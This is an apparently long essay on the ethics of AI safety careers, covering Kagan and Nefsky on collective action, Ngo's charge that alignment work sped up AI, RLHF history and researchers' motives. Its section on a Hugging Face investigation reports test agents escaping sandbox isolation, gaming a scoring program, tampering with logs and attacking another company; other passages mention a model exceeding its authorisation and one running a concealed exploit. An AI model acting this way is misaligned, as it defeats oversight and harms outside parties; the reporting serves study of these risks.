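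Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), looks for the benefit of each act in its expected effects. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order, so she should treat it as causing, on average, the rearing of one bird, and judge whether her dinner is worth that much suffering.

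Nefsky is not convinced that every collective outcome has a point at which one more act changes the outcome. Even where such points exist, she argues, the expected benefit may be trivial. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has argued that slack in real supply chains can make the effect of one purchase on meat production far smaller than the average effect per purchase.

Neither Nefsky nor Kagan was writing about AI, so applying their views to it takes some interpretation. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 researchers each find one piece of evidence that a new model deceives its testers. A regulator will delay the model once it has enough pieces, and the number it needs is equally likely to be any from one to 5,000. One researcher's piece makes a difference only if the regulator needs all 5,000, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance. If a delay would prevent a million deaths, Kagan would credit her with saving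 200 lives in expectation. If she knew that the regulator had already made up its mind, he would credit her with saving none through the delay.

On Nefsky's view, the same researcher helps as long as the regulator might refuse because there is too little evidence and might agree partly because there is enough. She doesn't need to estimate her chance of being decisive. But if she is certain that no amount of research will persuade the regulator, or that the company will withdraw the model anyway, her work is superfluous on Nefsky's view too. The view therefore gives people a reason to do the research if they expect to fail, but not if they are certain they will.

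Kagan and Nefsky would disagree most about a researcher whose job an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Kagan would find little reason for her to take it, because her expected effect is close to zero. Nefsky's conditions concern whether the outcome is open, so the researcher can meet them whoever else was available. This seems too generous, because the other candidate would have helped in the same way. The prospect of helping therefore gives neither of them a reason to take the job rather than leave it to the other.

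The title of a critical paper, *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sums up the general worry that if the outcome is the same either way, it is hard to see why anyone should bother to be among its causes. Asker makes a related objection by applying Nefsky's standards for rival views to Nefsky's own. One standard is that a minor inconvenience shouldn't outweigh a reason to act, and Asker argues that reasons based on helping don't reliably meet it. Researchers can use such a reason to choose between projects only if its strength rises with the good the work can be expected to do, and in that case their choice depends mostly on Kagan's calculation.

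Nefsky can reply that her argument about helping was never meant to settle each separate choice. She thinks the resulting obligation is "imperfect", a term she takes from Kant. Someone concerned about climate change ought to avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but does nothing wrong by driving on one particular Sunday. Whether they have done their duty depends on their choices over the years.

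### Duty, and the chemist who refused

That account of obligation fits AI safety fairly well. A person who says she had a duty to try, whatever the odds, may well be right that she ought to do something about a danger to everybody. But she could fulfil that duty through research, donations, political work or a different job that puts pressure on companies, so it doesn't require her to do research, let alone accept a particular post.

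Nefsky argues that duty doesn't free a researcher from asking whether her work achieves anything. Some philosophers say that it is unfair to leave a shared task to others, but if one person's share of the task does nothing, it isn't clear what she would be leaving to them. Nefsky thinks this difficulty extends to non-consequentialist theories generally, including Kant's. A researcher can therefore have a duty to contribute even when success is unlikely, but only if her work would contribute something.

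Bernard Williams's best-known example, from a 1973 essay, concerns a duty to refuse a job. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will exist whether or not he joins it, and that if he refuses, the job will probably go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results count, George should accept, because he would feed his family and slow down the weapons programme.

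Williams thinks George would be right to refuse, because a person is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than for what other people do after he declines. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments that make up his life. In Williams's view, requiring him to drop it whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome attacks his integrity, because it treats him as a mere channel for producing that outcome.

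The usual objection is that George puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare, since a keener man will take the job if he refuses. In a later essay, Williams answered this kind of charge by arguing that refusing is not self-indulgent when the person cares about what the weapons do, though it may be if he mostly cares about his image as a man who refuses. Williams also never claimed that integrity outweighs everything. In a companion example, a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought he probably should.

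A safety researcher with an offer from a frontier AI company may hear the same argument as George, that somebody will do the job and it had better be somebody who worries. Her case is less clear than his because she would be hired to reduce the danger, while he would be hired to build the weapon. If her real work would be to make the product good enough to sell, that difference largely disappears. Integrity can also be a reason to stay in the field. A researcher who has spent ten years trying to prevent a disaster may reasonably refuse to quit just because a new estimate slightly favours another career. But that reason no longer applies if her work stops serving the purpose she committed to.

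### Choosing as if for many people

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) proposes a rule that would often lead to the same decision as George's, but for a different reason. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, now thinks that alignment researchers did a lot to speed up AI capabilities. He blames a habit of justifying each project by its marginal effect. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the job she wants does some good. He compares such arguments to a fund manager saying that the market is a bubble but that he will sell before it bursts.

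His remedy is to assume that you are choosing for many more people than yourself. He argues that other researchers may copy you, or make the same choice because they reason as you do, and that your choice helps set the norms of the field. He also argues that underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it, because you matter most in the cases where you have more influence than you thought. Finally, he appeals to the Kantian idea that you should act only as you could want everyone to act. He thinks people who chose this way would be much less likely to join or stay at unethical organisations to limit the harm, and would prefer deep research to projects that help only at the margin.

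The rule can change a decision. Suppose 200 careful people are each considering a job at a reckless company. The first few to join would do a lot of good. Later ones would add less, and their good reputations would help the company recruit and reassure regulators. Suppose one recruit does 10 units of good, 50 do 250 between them, 100 do none on balance, and 200 do 2,000 units of harm. Each person would accept if she considered only her own effect and pictured herself as the first to join, but someone choosing one answer for all 200 would decline.

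But the best result in this case is for 50 of the 200 people to join, not for all of them to refuse. A rule that leads similar people to make the same choice divides up work poorly, because a field needs people to do different things. The 200 could do better with a more precise rule, such as joining only if you have a skill the company lacks. Ngo accepts that the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, and that following it may lose some value. He would still rather people applied it too often than too seldom, partly because following it makes them easier to trust.

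The grounds for the rule also differ in strength. Whether other people copy a choice is a question of fact, and a little-known junior researcher can't assume that she is choosing for hundreds. Nefsky's argument about duty applies to the Kantian ground. Even when everyone acting a certain way would be bad, a person can still ask what difference it makes if she does.

A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that most people could live by his standard. In 2023, the commenter's research group discussed ways of making language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, and decided not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this, and later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The commenter expected that people who have to keep giving up rewards will usually come to believe that the rewarding choice does no harm. Another commenter replied that he could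 probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but cared far more about staying alive. Ngo answered that he mainly hoped to influence a few leaders, whose example would make the standard easier for everyone else to live by.

Someone who doubts that the research will succeed may still have a reason to stay in the field. If every doubter left, only believers would remain to judge whether its methods work, and they might be slow to notice a failure.

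### When interest is a justification

Some researchers work on AI safety because they find the problems absorbing. If the research does no harm and whoever pays for it is content to fund the pursuit of knowledge, interest is as good a reason to do it as it is in mathematics. The chance of making AI safe then hardly matters, just as number theorists don't have to show that their theorems will save lives.

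Interest can also be a practical reason to choose a topic, because people work better on what they enjoy, but a difference in usefulness can outweigh this advantage. Suppose a researcher would be twice as productive on a topic she loves as on one that bores her, but the boring topic is three times as useful per unit of work. She would do 50% more good on the boring topic, if she could keep working on it for long enough.

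Ngo gives curiosity a larger role. He thinks research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and honest people do it, and he distrusts projects whose authors can defend them only by forecasting their effects. This would suit a pessimist, who could do good science without an opinion about when advanced AI will arrive. But understanding how AI systems work can also help people build stronger ones, and Ngo praises MIRI for keeping its research private by default because of this danger. A researcher led by curiosity therefore still has to consider what others could do with her results, and may have to leave some of the most interesting ones unpublished.

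Interest alone explains a researcher's choice of problem when she gives some other justification that has no influence on what she does. Suppose she tells people that she studies a puzzle because solving it may prevent a catastrophe, and then learns that the solution wouldn't help. If she carries on as before and looks for a new connection with catastrophe, her interest in the puzzle was the reason all along. The puzzle may still be worth solving, but she has been accepting money, and perhaps admiration, on the grounds that her work might prevent a catastrophe.

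### What a doubtful researcher owes to others

A researcher who thinks her work is very unlikely to make AI safe does little harm by not mentioning this to a friend, but she shouldn't let a donor believe otherwise, because the donor could have spent the money on something else. Marušić notes in *Belief and Difficult Action* that someone who promises to do what she may well fail to do risks misleading the person she promises. A grant application contains promises of this sort. The applicant can promise what is up to her, including doing the experiments, spending the money as agreed and reporting the results even if they are embarrassing, but she can't promise that the work will make AI safe.

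A donor choosing between projects needs a prediction of whether they will succeed, much like an imaginary bookmaker in Marušić's paper who sells bets on other people's projects. An applicant might answer, in the spirit of Marušić's theory, that a person in the middle of a difficult task should think about how to do it and not about the odds. That may be good advice for her, but the donor still needs a prediction. She can give her estimate, say how unsure of it she is, and explain what the work would be good for if the larger aim failed. If her real reason is that the problem fascinates her, she should say that too, at least to a donor who is paying for something else.

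An applicant who is candid about low odds may lose the grant. If she admits to a 2% chance of success and a rival with the same prospects claims 40%, the rival will often get the money, and funding the most confident applicants doesn't improve the field. One honest applicant can't solve this problem. Exaggerating doesn't solve it either, because donors who hear 40% from everyone can no longer tell good projects from bad ones. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" rejects lying out of a similar concern for trust. Donors can do more than applicants to solve the problem, by asking for estimates in advance, keeping a record of them, and not punishing people for low ones.

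A researcher owes her employer honest work, but she doesn't have to pretend to be optimistic. If she thinks her company's safety plan will fail, she should tell the people who rely on her judgement, particularly if they are about to release a model because of it. She needn't resign over every doubt. Ngo suggests that people in her position say publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and then admit it when one of those beliefs turns out to be false or they change their minds. She might say, for example, that she will stay as long as the company delays models that fail her tests. He prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because no one person has to answer for a group statement. Employees may have contracts that forbid some disclosures, and speaking out can end a career, so the duty to speak is stronger for senior people who can bear the consequences.

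The public can't question a safety researcher as a donor or an employer can, and mostly learns of her work through other people's summaries. She can't correct every headline, but she can describe her results in terms that are hard to misuse. For example, she can report that she found no sign of deception in 400 tests, and she should object if her company claims on the strength of those tests that the model is safe, since they don't show that. She doesn't have to include her private forecast of doom in every paper, since it is one person's opinion and may be irrelevant to the result. But if a journalist or a legislator asks her whether the research is on course to make AI safe, she should give the same answer she would give a colleague.

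## What safety research has been used for

Researchers who doubt that their work will make AI safe may tell donors that it will be useful in other ways. That claim is easier to check than a forecast, because people have been using the results of safety research for years. They have used them to warn that AI systems are dangerous, to decide whether to release models, and to build popular chatbots. This last use may have brought the danger closer.

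### Research as a warning

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes what the company would want from its research if advanced AI couldn't be made safe. Anthropic didn't know how hard the problem was, so it planned for three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely good enough. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's role would then be to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the alarm might be a call to halt AI progress while researchers kept working on the problem.

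Both main kinds of safety research at Anthropic would help raise the alarm. If researchers keep failing to make systems safe, their failures are evidence that the problem is too hard. Those who measure systems' safety can then demonstrate the danger to doubters. A pessimist could therefore expect all her methods to fail and still have a reason to test them, as long as somebody acts on the results.

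Failure is weak evidence, though, because a company that has tried twenty methods without success can always say that the next one will work. Researchers would have a stronger case if they could explain why a whole class of methods must fail, or catch a system doing something dangerous despite those methods. Anthropic also expected that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed. In that case, safety tests would give good results for years and bad ones only when it was too late. Anthropic concluded that it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

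When readers on a forum asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was, an employee replied that opinions inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread, with hardly any empirical evidence either way. Some readers thought that a company with those beliefs should not be building ever larger models. Anthropic answers in *Core views* that the most serious problems may appear only in large models, so researchers need such models to find them. This means that the company with the evidence for warning the public also has a product to sell, and would lose a lot of money by giving the warning.

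### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their report.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board, even though each was in a separate sandbox (a computing environment that should have isolated it). Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR, about 700 agents joined the attack on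 Hugging Face, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, nearly six weeks before the investigators' report came out. The report added that the agents had attacked another company to fool a scoring program. That is a more general fault than attacking to get the answers, and it affects what OpenAI should do next. OpenAI could have concentrated on securing the answers if the agents had only been after those, but it would now need to look at how it rewards agents in training. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last one people get. That is an opinion, but she had studied the agents' behaviour from inside the company.

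Much remains unknown. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so six days was probably too short to answer most of these questions.

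It is also hard to say how independent the investigation was. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, states that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text. Readers have to trust the investigators on this. One critic complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for letting outsiders in. The critic wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as air-accident investigators. The attack itself also gave OpenAI plenty of reason to tighten its controls, so nobody can attribute every later improvement to the report.

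### A release called off

In September 2026, tests seem to have directly changed a decision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

This is probably the best recent example for a pessimist who wants her work to be useful. The tests could be useful whether or not the people who ran them believed anyone would ever solve alignment, as long as a company had a decision to make and its managers would accept a bad result as a reason to wait. Research on how to detect an agent that exceeds its instructions would have been worth doing even if nobody knew how to build an agent that never exceeds them.

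But the news report doesn't show how much the tests influenced OpenAI's decision. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often the model failed, what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted, and whether OpenAI would have released the model that autumn without the tests, after a summer of bad publicity. A model can also do damage outside the company without being released, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test. And if OpenAI uses the results to repair the model and then sells it, the research will have helped to finish the product as well as delaying it.

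### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Alignment research helped produce ChatGPT in 2022 through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method was meant for tasks in which people can recognise a good result but can't write down a formula for it. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 answers were enough to train the robot without a formula for a backflip.

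To apply RLHF to a language model, developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text. Such a model knows a lot but is awkward to use. If someone asks it a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Training then usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
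2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. The developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores is meant to predict which answer a person would prefer: P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. With a lead of two points it is 88%.
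3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developers subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, it tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

People give feedback by comparing examples, not by stating what they value in general, so the reward model has to generalise from their choices. It can learn to score answers that sound right higher than answers that are right, since a tired or ill-informed rater may not notice the difference. Alignment researchers worried more that people would one day be unable to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. Christiano and others therefore saw RLHF as a first step towards methods in which AI systems would help people judge such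 work.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, over 100 times as many. A company could now get a better product without paying for a bigger model, or a much better product by applying the method to its biggest model.

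ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used techniques from InstructGPT. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, much of its code came from WebGPT, a project that let GPT models search the web. Ngo, who was at OpenAI in 2021, remembers colleagues presenting WebGPT as alignment work, on the theory that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers joined the project because they cared about alignment. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time recalls telling everyone involved that the theory was obviously bad.

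Other companies also used alignment research to build chatbots. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to be too simple to work. He later said of models trained without it, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", and the company later sold that assistant's successors as Claude.

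Companies have also used safety research to decide what their products will refuse to do. OpenAI's early work on this began when users got GPT-2 to write pornography, some of it involving children. Ngo recalls that most alignment researchers there saw the resulting filters and monitoring as practice for stopping more dangerous uses. He thinks companies later used "harmlessness" as a cover for political censorship. One commenter wondered whether this was avoidable, since blocking pornography was a natural way to test methods that would later stop a model from explaining how to make biological weapons. People who use these products today still get some protection from abuse, whatever happens with more advanced AI.

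### The charge that alignment research sped up AI

Ngo bases his charge that alignment researchers sped up AI largely on the history of these chatbots. He calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI because it brought many billions of dollars into the field. He also argues that the researchers' work on language models differed little from what a far-sighted person would have done to make AI as capable as possible. At all three leading companies, people who called themselves alignment researchers enlarged the language models and then added RLHF. The better supervision methods that were supposed to follow mostly never came. Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI systems, and Ngo suspects that the company can no longer reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

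Some of this history rests on his memory and on what colleagues told him. He accused Dario Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on how larger models improve, but withdrew the accusation after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. His broader account is harder to dismiss because the papers and products exist and the people who made them often described them as alignment work.

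In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He described the simplest plausible way to align an AI system as having people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and training it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to fail in important cases, such as when people can't judge an action's consequences or when a system behaves well until it can do irreparable harm. But he argued that researchers had to get the simple version working before they could study its failures or tell whether a more complicated method was better.

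Christiano also thought that RLHF had made little difference to the speed of AI progress. In his view, a company could have had much the same effect on the world as ChatGPT did by training a chatbot to imitate examples of good conversations. But he did not claim that all RLHF research was beneficial, and he warned against assuming that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment.

Ngo finds the claim about imitation implausible and cites the InstructGPT result against it. He says the 175-billion-parameter model that lost the comparison had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which would make the result a direct test of imitation. But Ouyang and colleagues' main comparison was with GPT-3 itself. They separately tested models with supervised fine-tuning, which did better than GPT-3 but worse than models of the same size with RLHF. The results therefore support Ngo's view that RLHF added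 something, but leave open whether Christiano is right that a chatbot without it would have been good enough to start the race.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, raised another doubt, that InstructGPT may have learned the tastes of its own raters. Ouyang and colleagues had tried to check for this by including raters who had produced no training data, and those raters had similar preferences. Ngo conceded in the comments that Barnes's point might reduce the hundredfold advantage considerably. He said his real complaint was that Christiano, who had co-written the paper, had analysed the effects of RLHF without mentioning such a striking result.

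The two sides also disagree about whether someone else would have done the same work. A critic of Christiano's post guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. A defender answered that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. That reduces the responsibility of the researchers who developed the method, but less than it seems to, because Schulman had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety and, as Ngo points out, the people most likely to build such a chatbot first were nearly all in the same movement. If each of them went ahead because another would, their combined effect was large even though each person's effect may have been small.

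### Whether an earlier start was worse

Christiano also defended RLHF research on the grounds that faster progress early on could mean slower progress later. He worried about an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power or easy improvements that would let AI advance suddenly once people began using it. He argued that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up.

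According to one commenter, defenders of the argument accept that the early work makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but they expect AI to improve more slowly once it is nearly dangerous, because less hardware will exist by then. Suppose that without the early work, AI would become nearly dangerous in January 2030 and dangerous in January 2031. With it, AI would become nearly dangerous in January 2027 and dangerous in January 2029. Researchers would have two years instead of one with the systems they most need to study, but dangerous AI would arrive two years sooner. The trade is good only if the extra year with those systems is worth more than the three years of earlier preparation it replaces.

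Ngo objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up nearly everything. Someone who wanted better algorithms would assume hardware would hold AI back later, while someone else was trying to get more hardware. AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so a shortage of money has not slowed AI development. Another commenter thought AI might start to automate its own development just as spending on hardware was growing fastest, which would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. Nobody yet knows how fast the last stage will be, so the argument remains untested.

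Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most substantial reply from inside a company. He admitted that he would have made most of the choices Ngo criticises, and that he ought to change course if they had done harm. But he thought Ngo had left out the benefits. Current AI systems mostly don't cause the havoc they could. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for work that a program can't check, including some safety research. Marks believes that alignment researchers probably contributed to all of these. He also thinks that any real progress in alignment will make AI more profitable, because many of the faults customers complain about are alignment faults. Evidence that alignment work sped up AI therefore doesn't by itself show that the work was a mistake.

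Ngo replied that most of the things that went well were luck. He declined to weigh the harms against the benefits because he doubts anyone can reliably say what would have happened otherwise. He isn't confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, and he mainly accuses the researchers of reasoning in a way that would have justified whatever they wanted to do. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that RLHF did more harm than good. If a researcher in 2018 had put her chance of helping at 60% and of doing equal harm at 40%, as in the earlier calculation, she could not tell from events since then whether she had been right.

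The discussion produced some advice for choosing projects. One commenter argued that companies will fix any fault that embarrasses them or puts off customers, so a researcher who fixes it does little except bring the product out sooner. The commenter recommended working on problems that companies can't easily see. Another objected that a company may notice and patch a problem that isn't obvious enough to make the world stop and solve it properly. A third thought that a company that can't control its current model can't sell it, so it can't easily pay for the next one. If so, even successful research on today's faults removes something that slows AI development. All three arguments make a project's value depend on what the company would have done without it, which researchers seldom know.

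### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much of what passes for progress in safety is just progress in AI generally. They gave a large set of language models standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and similar abilities. They then used principal component analysis to give each model a general capability score, which is the weighted sum of its test scores that captures as much of the variation between the models as possible. They also gave the models a range of safety tests and calculated how closely the ranking on each test matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

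About half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability, a co-author recalled in the comments on *What just happened?*. These included tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do. A company could raise its score on such a test by building a larger model, then announce that it had made AI safer. The paper's title refers to this practice. On some other tests, more capable models did worse. For example, they know more about biology and chemistry, so they scored worse on a test that counts knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger.

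Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a safety test report its correlation with capability, instead of relying on a verbal argument that the test is relevant. A high correlation gives a researcher who wants to make a difference reason to think the problem may go away as models improve, whether or not she works on it. The problem can still matter, since a model that gives correct medical advice is both more capable and safer for patients. A low correlation doesn't by itself make a test valuable, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

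The method also can't settle the dispute between Ngo and Christiano, because it compares finished models and can't show whether a piece of safety research caused anyone to build a more capable one. The figures are also old. When the author described them in August 2026, another commenter asked for results from 2025 and 2026 models, and nobody in the discussion had any. The overlap may be very different in newer models, because developers now train models to act for hours at a time, and a model that can pursue a long task won't necessarily stay within its instructions.

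### False reassurance

Safety research can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described how the company once prepared researchers for questions about human extinction. It told them to compare the idea to science fiction, say that the company's AI would be "safe by design" because a team of experts was building it, and then move on to medicine and climate. The commenter blamed middle managers who didn't understand the subject, and said that changing the policy took months of internal effort. Until then, DeepMind was using the existence of a safety team to discourage questions about safety, whatever the team believed.

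Anthropic has reported that when its model Mythos Preview wrote a line of code that activated an exploit, researchers saw activity inside the model that they associated with concealed or deceptive actions. One commenter offered this as evidence that methods for detecting deception were making progress. Another offered to bet $90 against $10 that people would look back and agree that no method of this period had come close to detecting it reliably. Both could be right, because an unreliable method can still provide useful evidence when it detects something, even though its failure to detect anything proves very little.

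Even an honest and fairly good test can make things worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive, and a test catches half of all deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 11%. A reckless company that would have released the model without the test now withholds it if it fails, so the chance that the company releases a deceptive model falls from 20% to 10%. A cautious company that refuses to release any model with more than a 15% chance of being deceptive would have withheld this one. With the test, the company releases the model if it passes, so the chance that it releases a deceptive model rises from zero to 10%.

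Nobody in this example lied or misread the result. The cautious company may even have decided well, since it also gets to release a useful model in the 80% of cases where the model is honest. Whether the researcher has made the public safer depends on which kind of company uses her test and on whether 15% was a sensible limit. She has less reason to worry about false reassurance if the company she works with will release its models regardless than if her results might lead a regulator to withdraw an objection.

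People who are certain that safety measures will eventually fail also object that preventing small accidents will lead companies to build more powerful systems and depend on them more, so the eventual failure will do more damage. If an early disaster would kill a million people and a later one a billion, safety research that prevents the early one saves lives on balance only if it keeps the chance of the later one below 1 in 1,000. A pessimist who thinks that is impossible might conclude that she should let the early disaster happen.

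That conclusion assumes that people would stop after the early disaster. If they carried on, they would suffer both disasters. The conclusion also assumes that nobody could use the time before the later disaster to find a better method or agree on a ban. The attack on Hugging Face was a much smaller event, but it didn't stop OpenAI from planning to release a new model three months later. OpenAI called off that release only after testing the model.

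## What researchers say about their own motives

What researchers say about themselves is the most direct evidence of why they chose safety research, since the uses people have found for the work don't show why anyone chose to do it. A few researchers have explained their choices at length. They like discussing their reasons in public, so they may not be typical of the field. They also differ in how likely they think failure is.

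### Five beliefs and a 14% chance

Buck Shlegeris's *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020) is the edited transcript of a talk he gave to a student club at Stanford on 19 January 2020, when he worked at MIRI. He wanted to set out the argument that persuaded him, whether or not it ought to persuade anyone else. The argument has five steps. He called them cruxes because he would have considered other work if he had stopped believing any of them.

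Shlegeris was 95% sure of the first step, that artificial general intelligence would transform a world like today's. He meant that it would make detailed plans for the years afterwards pointless, as an imminent alien invasion would. The effect would depend heavily on price, since a machine that did an hour of human intellectual work for $500,000 would change very little, while one that did it for $10 would change almost everything.

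The second, at 60%, is that such AI could plausibly arrive within fifty years, and before anything else that would upset everyone's plans, such as a nuclear war. One of his rough arguments used Laplace's law of succession. If people have tried something for n years without success, and nothing else is known about their chances, the law puts the chance of success next year at 1/(n + 2). After 60 years of attempts to build general AI, that comes to 1 in 62 for the next year and about 45% for the next fifty, though Shlegeris said around 40%. A commenter objected that the formula assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, so that assumption largely determines the answer. Shlegeris said he would rethink his life plans if he learned that general AI was more than fifty years away, because he couldn't see how his research would still matter by then.

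He thought the third step, that technical work done early can help, was rather shaky. He argued that people building a spaceship to Mars will remember to pack food without decades of prior research. He could think of only one technical problem that anyone had usefully solved twenty years ahead, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and he suspected that those cryptographers simply liked theoretical puzzles. He was more persuaded by an analogy with computer security, where a secure operating system is much easier to build if its designers think about security from the beginning. He gave this step 70%.

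He also gave 70% to the fourth step, that developers would use a good solution if they had one. He expected them to use one that added only 10% to the cost, but feared that a safe system would take three years longer to build than an unsafe one. He gave 50% to the last step, that his own research was the right kind, and couldn't say much about it because MIRI kept its research private by default.

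Each figure assumes that the earlier steps are true, so the chance that all five are true is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 14%. This is roughly the chance that Shlegeris's reasons for choosing this work over other work were correct, not the chance that AI will be safe or that he would make the difference. One commenter was surprised that it was so high. He put the chance of any one researcher's work leading to a good outcome below 1%, and thought the work worthwhile only because so much was at stake. The two figures may well measure different things.

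Shlegeris noted afterwards that 14% was somewhat lower than one would expect from his enthusiasm for the work. Either he had misjudged a step or he was enthusiastic for other reasons as well.

Shlegeris's five beliefs explain why he thought the field worth entering much better than they explain why he worked at MIRI. When he was choosing between MIRI and Paul Christiano, Christiano told him that his work would be four times worse at MIRI. But MIRI wanted people who were good at a kind of programming he was good at, and Christiano wanted machine-learning skills that he lacked. Shlegeris then counted the people on each side whom he considered much smarter than himself. MIRI had two, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran it, and the other side had only Christiano, so he chose MIRI. "I don't think it makes me sound very virtuous," he told the students. By 2020 he had come to share many of Christiano's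 views, but he stayed because MIRI suited his skills, and he mostly let Soares tell him which technical problems to work on.

### Hubinger's hard problems

Evan Hubinger made a more recent case for the research in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a public version of a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he worries that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. Like Leike, he points out that nobody has yet had to oversee models smarter than people. The misaligned models researchers have caught were easy to catch, partly because they wrote out their bad reasoning. And companies have done little training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which would reward a system for acquiring money and influence.

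At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the risk from three ways a model might acquire dangerous goals. He gave a 5–10% chance that learning to predict text would cause a catastrophic problem by itself, 10–15% that further training would bring out a misaligned character, and 20–25% that training on long tasks would produce a system with harmful aims of its own. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is between 32% and 43%. By late 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5% and still considered the third danger the most worrying. So he doesn't clearly expect failure. His argument for the research is that alignment could still turn out to be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that nobody has much evidence against this.

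Hubinger would like AI systems to do most of the work on the hard problems eventually, but he gives several reasons for people to work on them now. Somebody has to align those systems first, which may require solving some of the hard problems. People who haven't studied a problem can't give useful feedback to an AI system that is studying it. The systems will probably still need a lot of human help, and a company racing its competitors may not have time to do all the work at the end.

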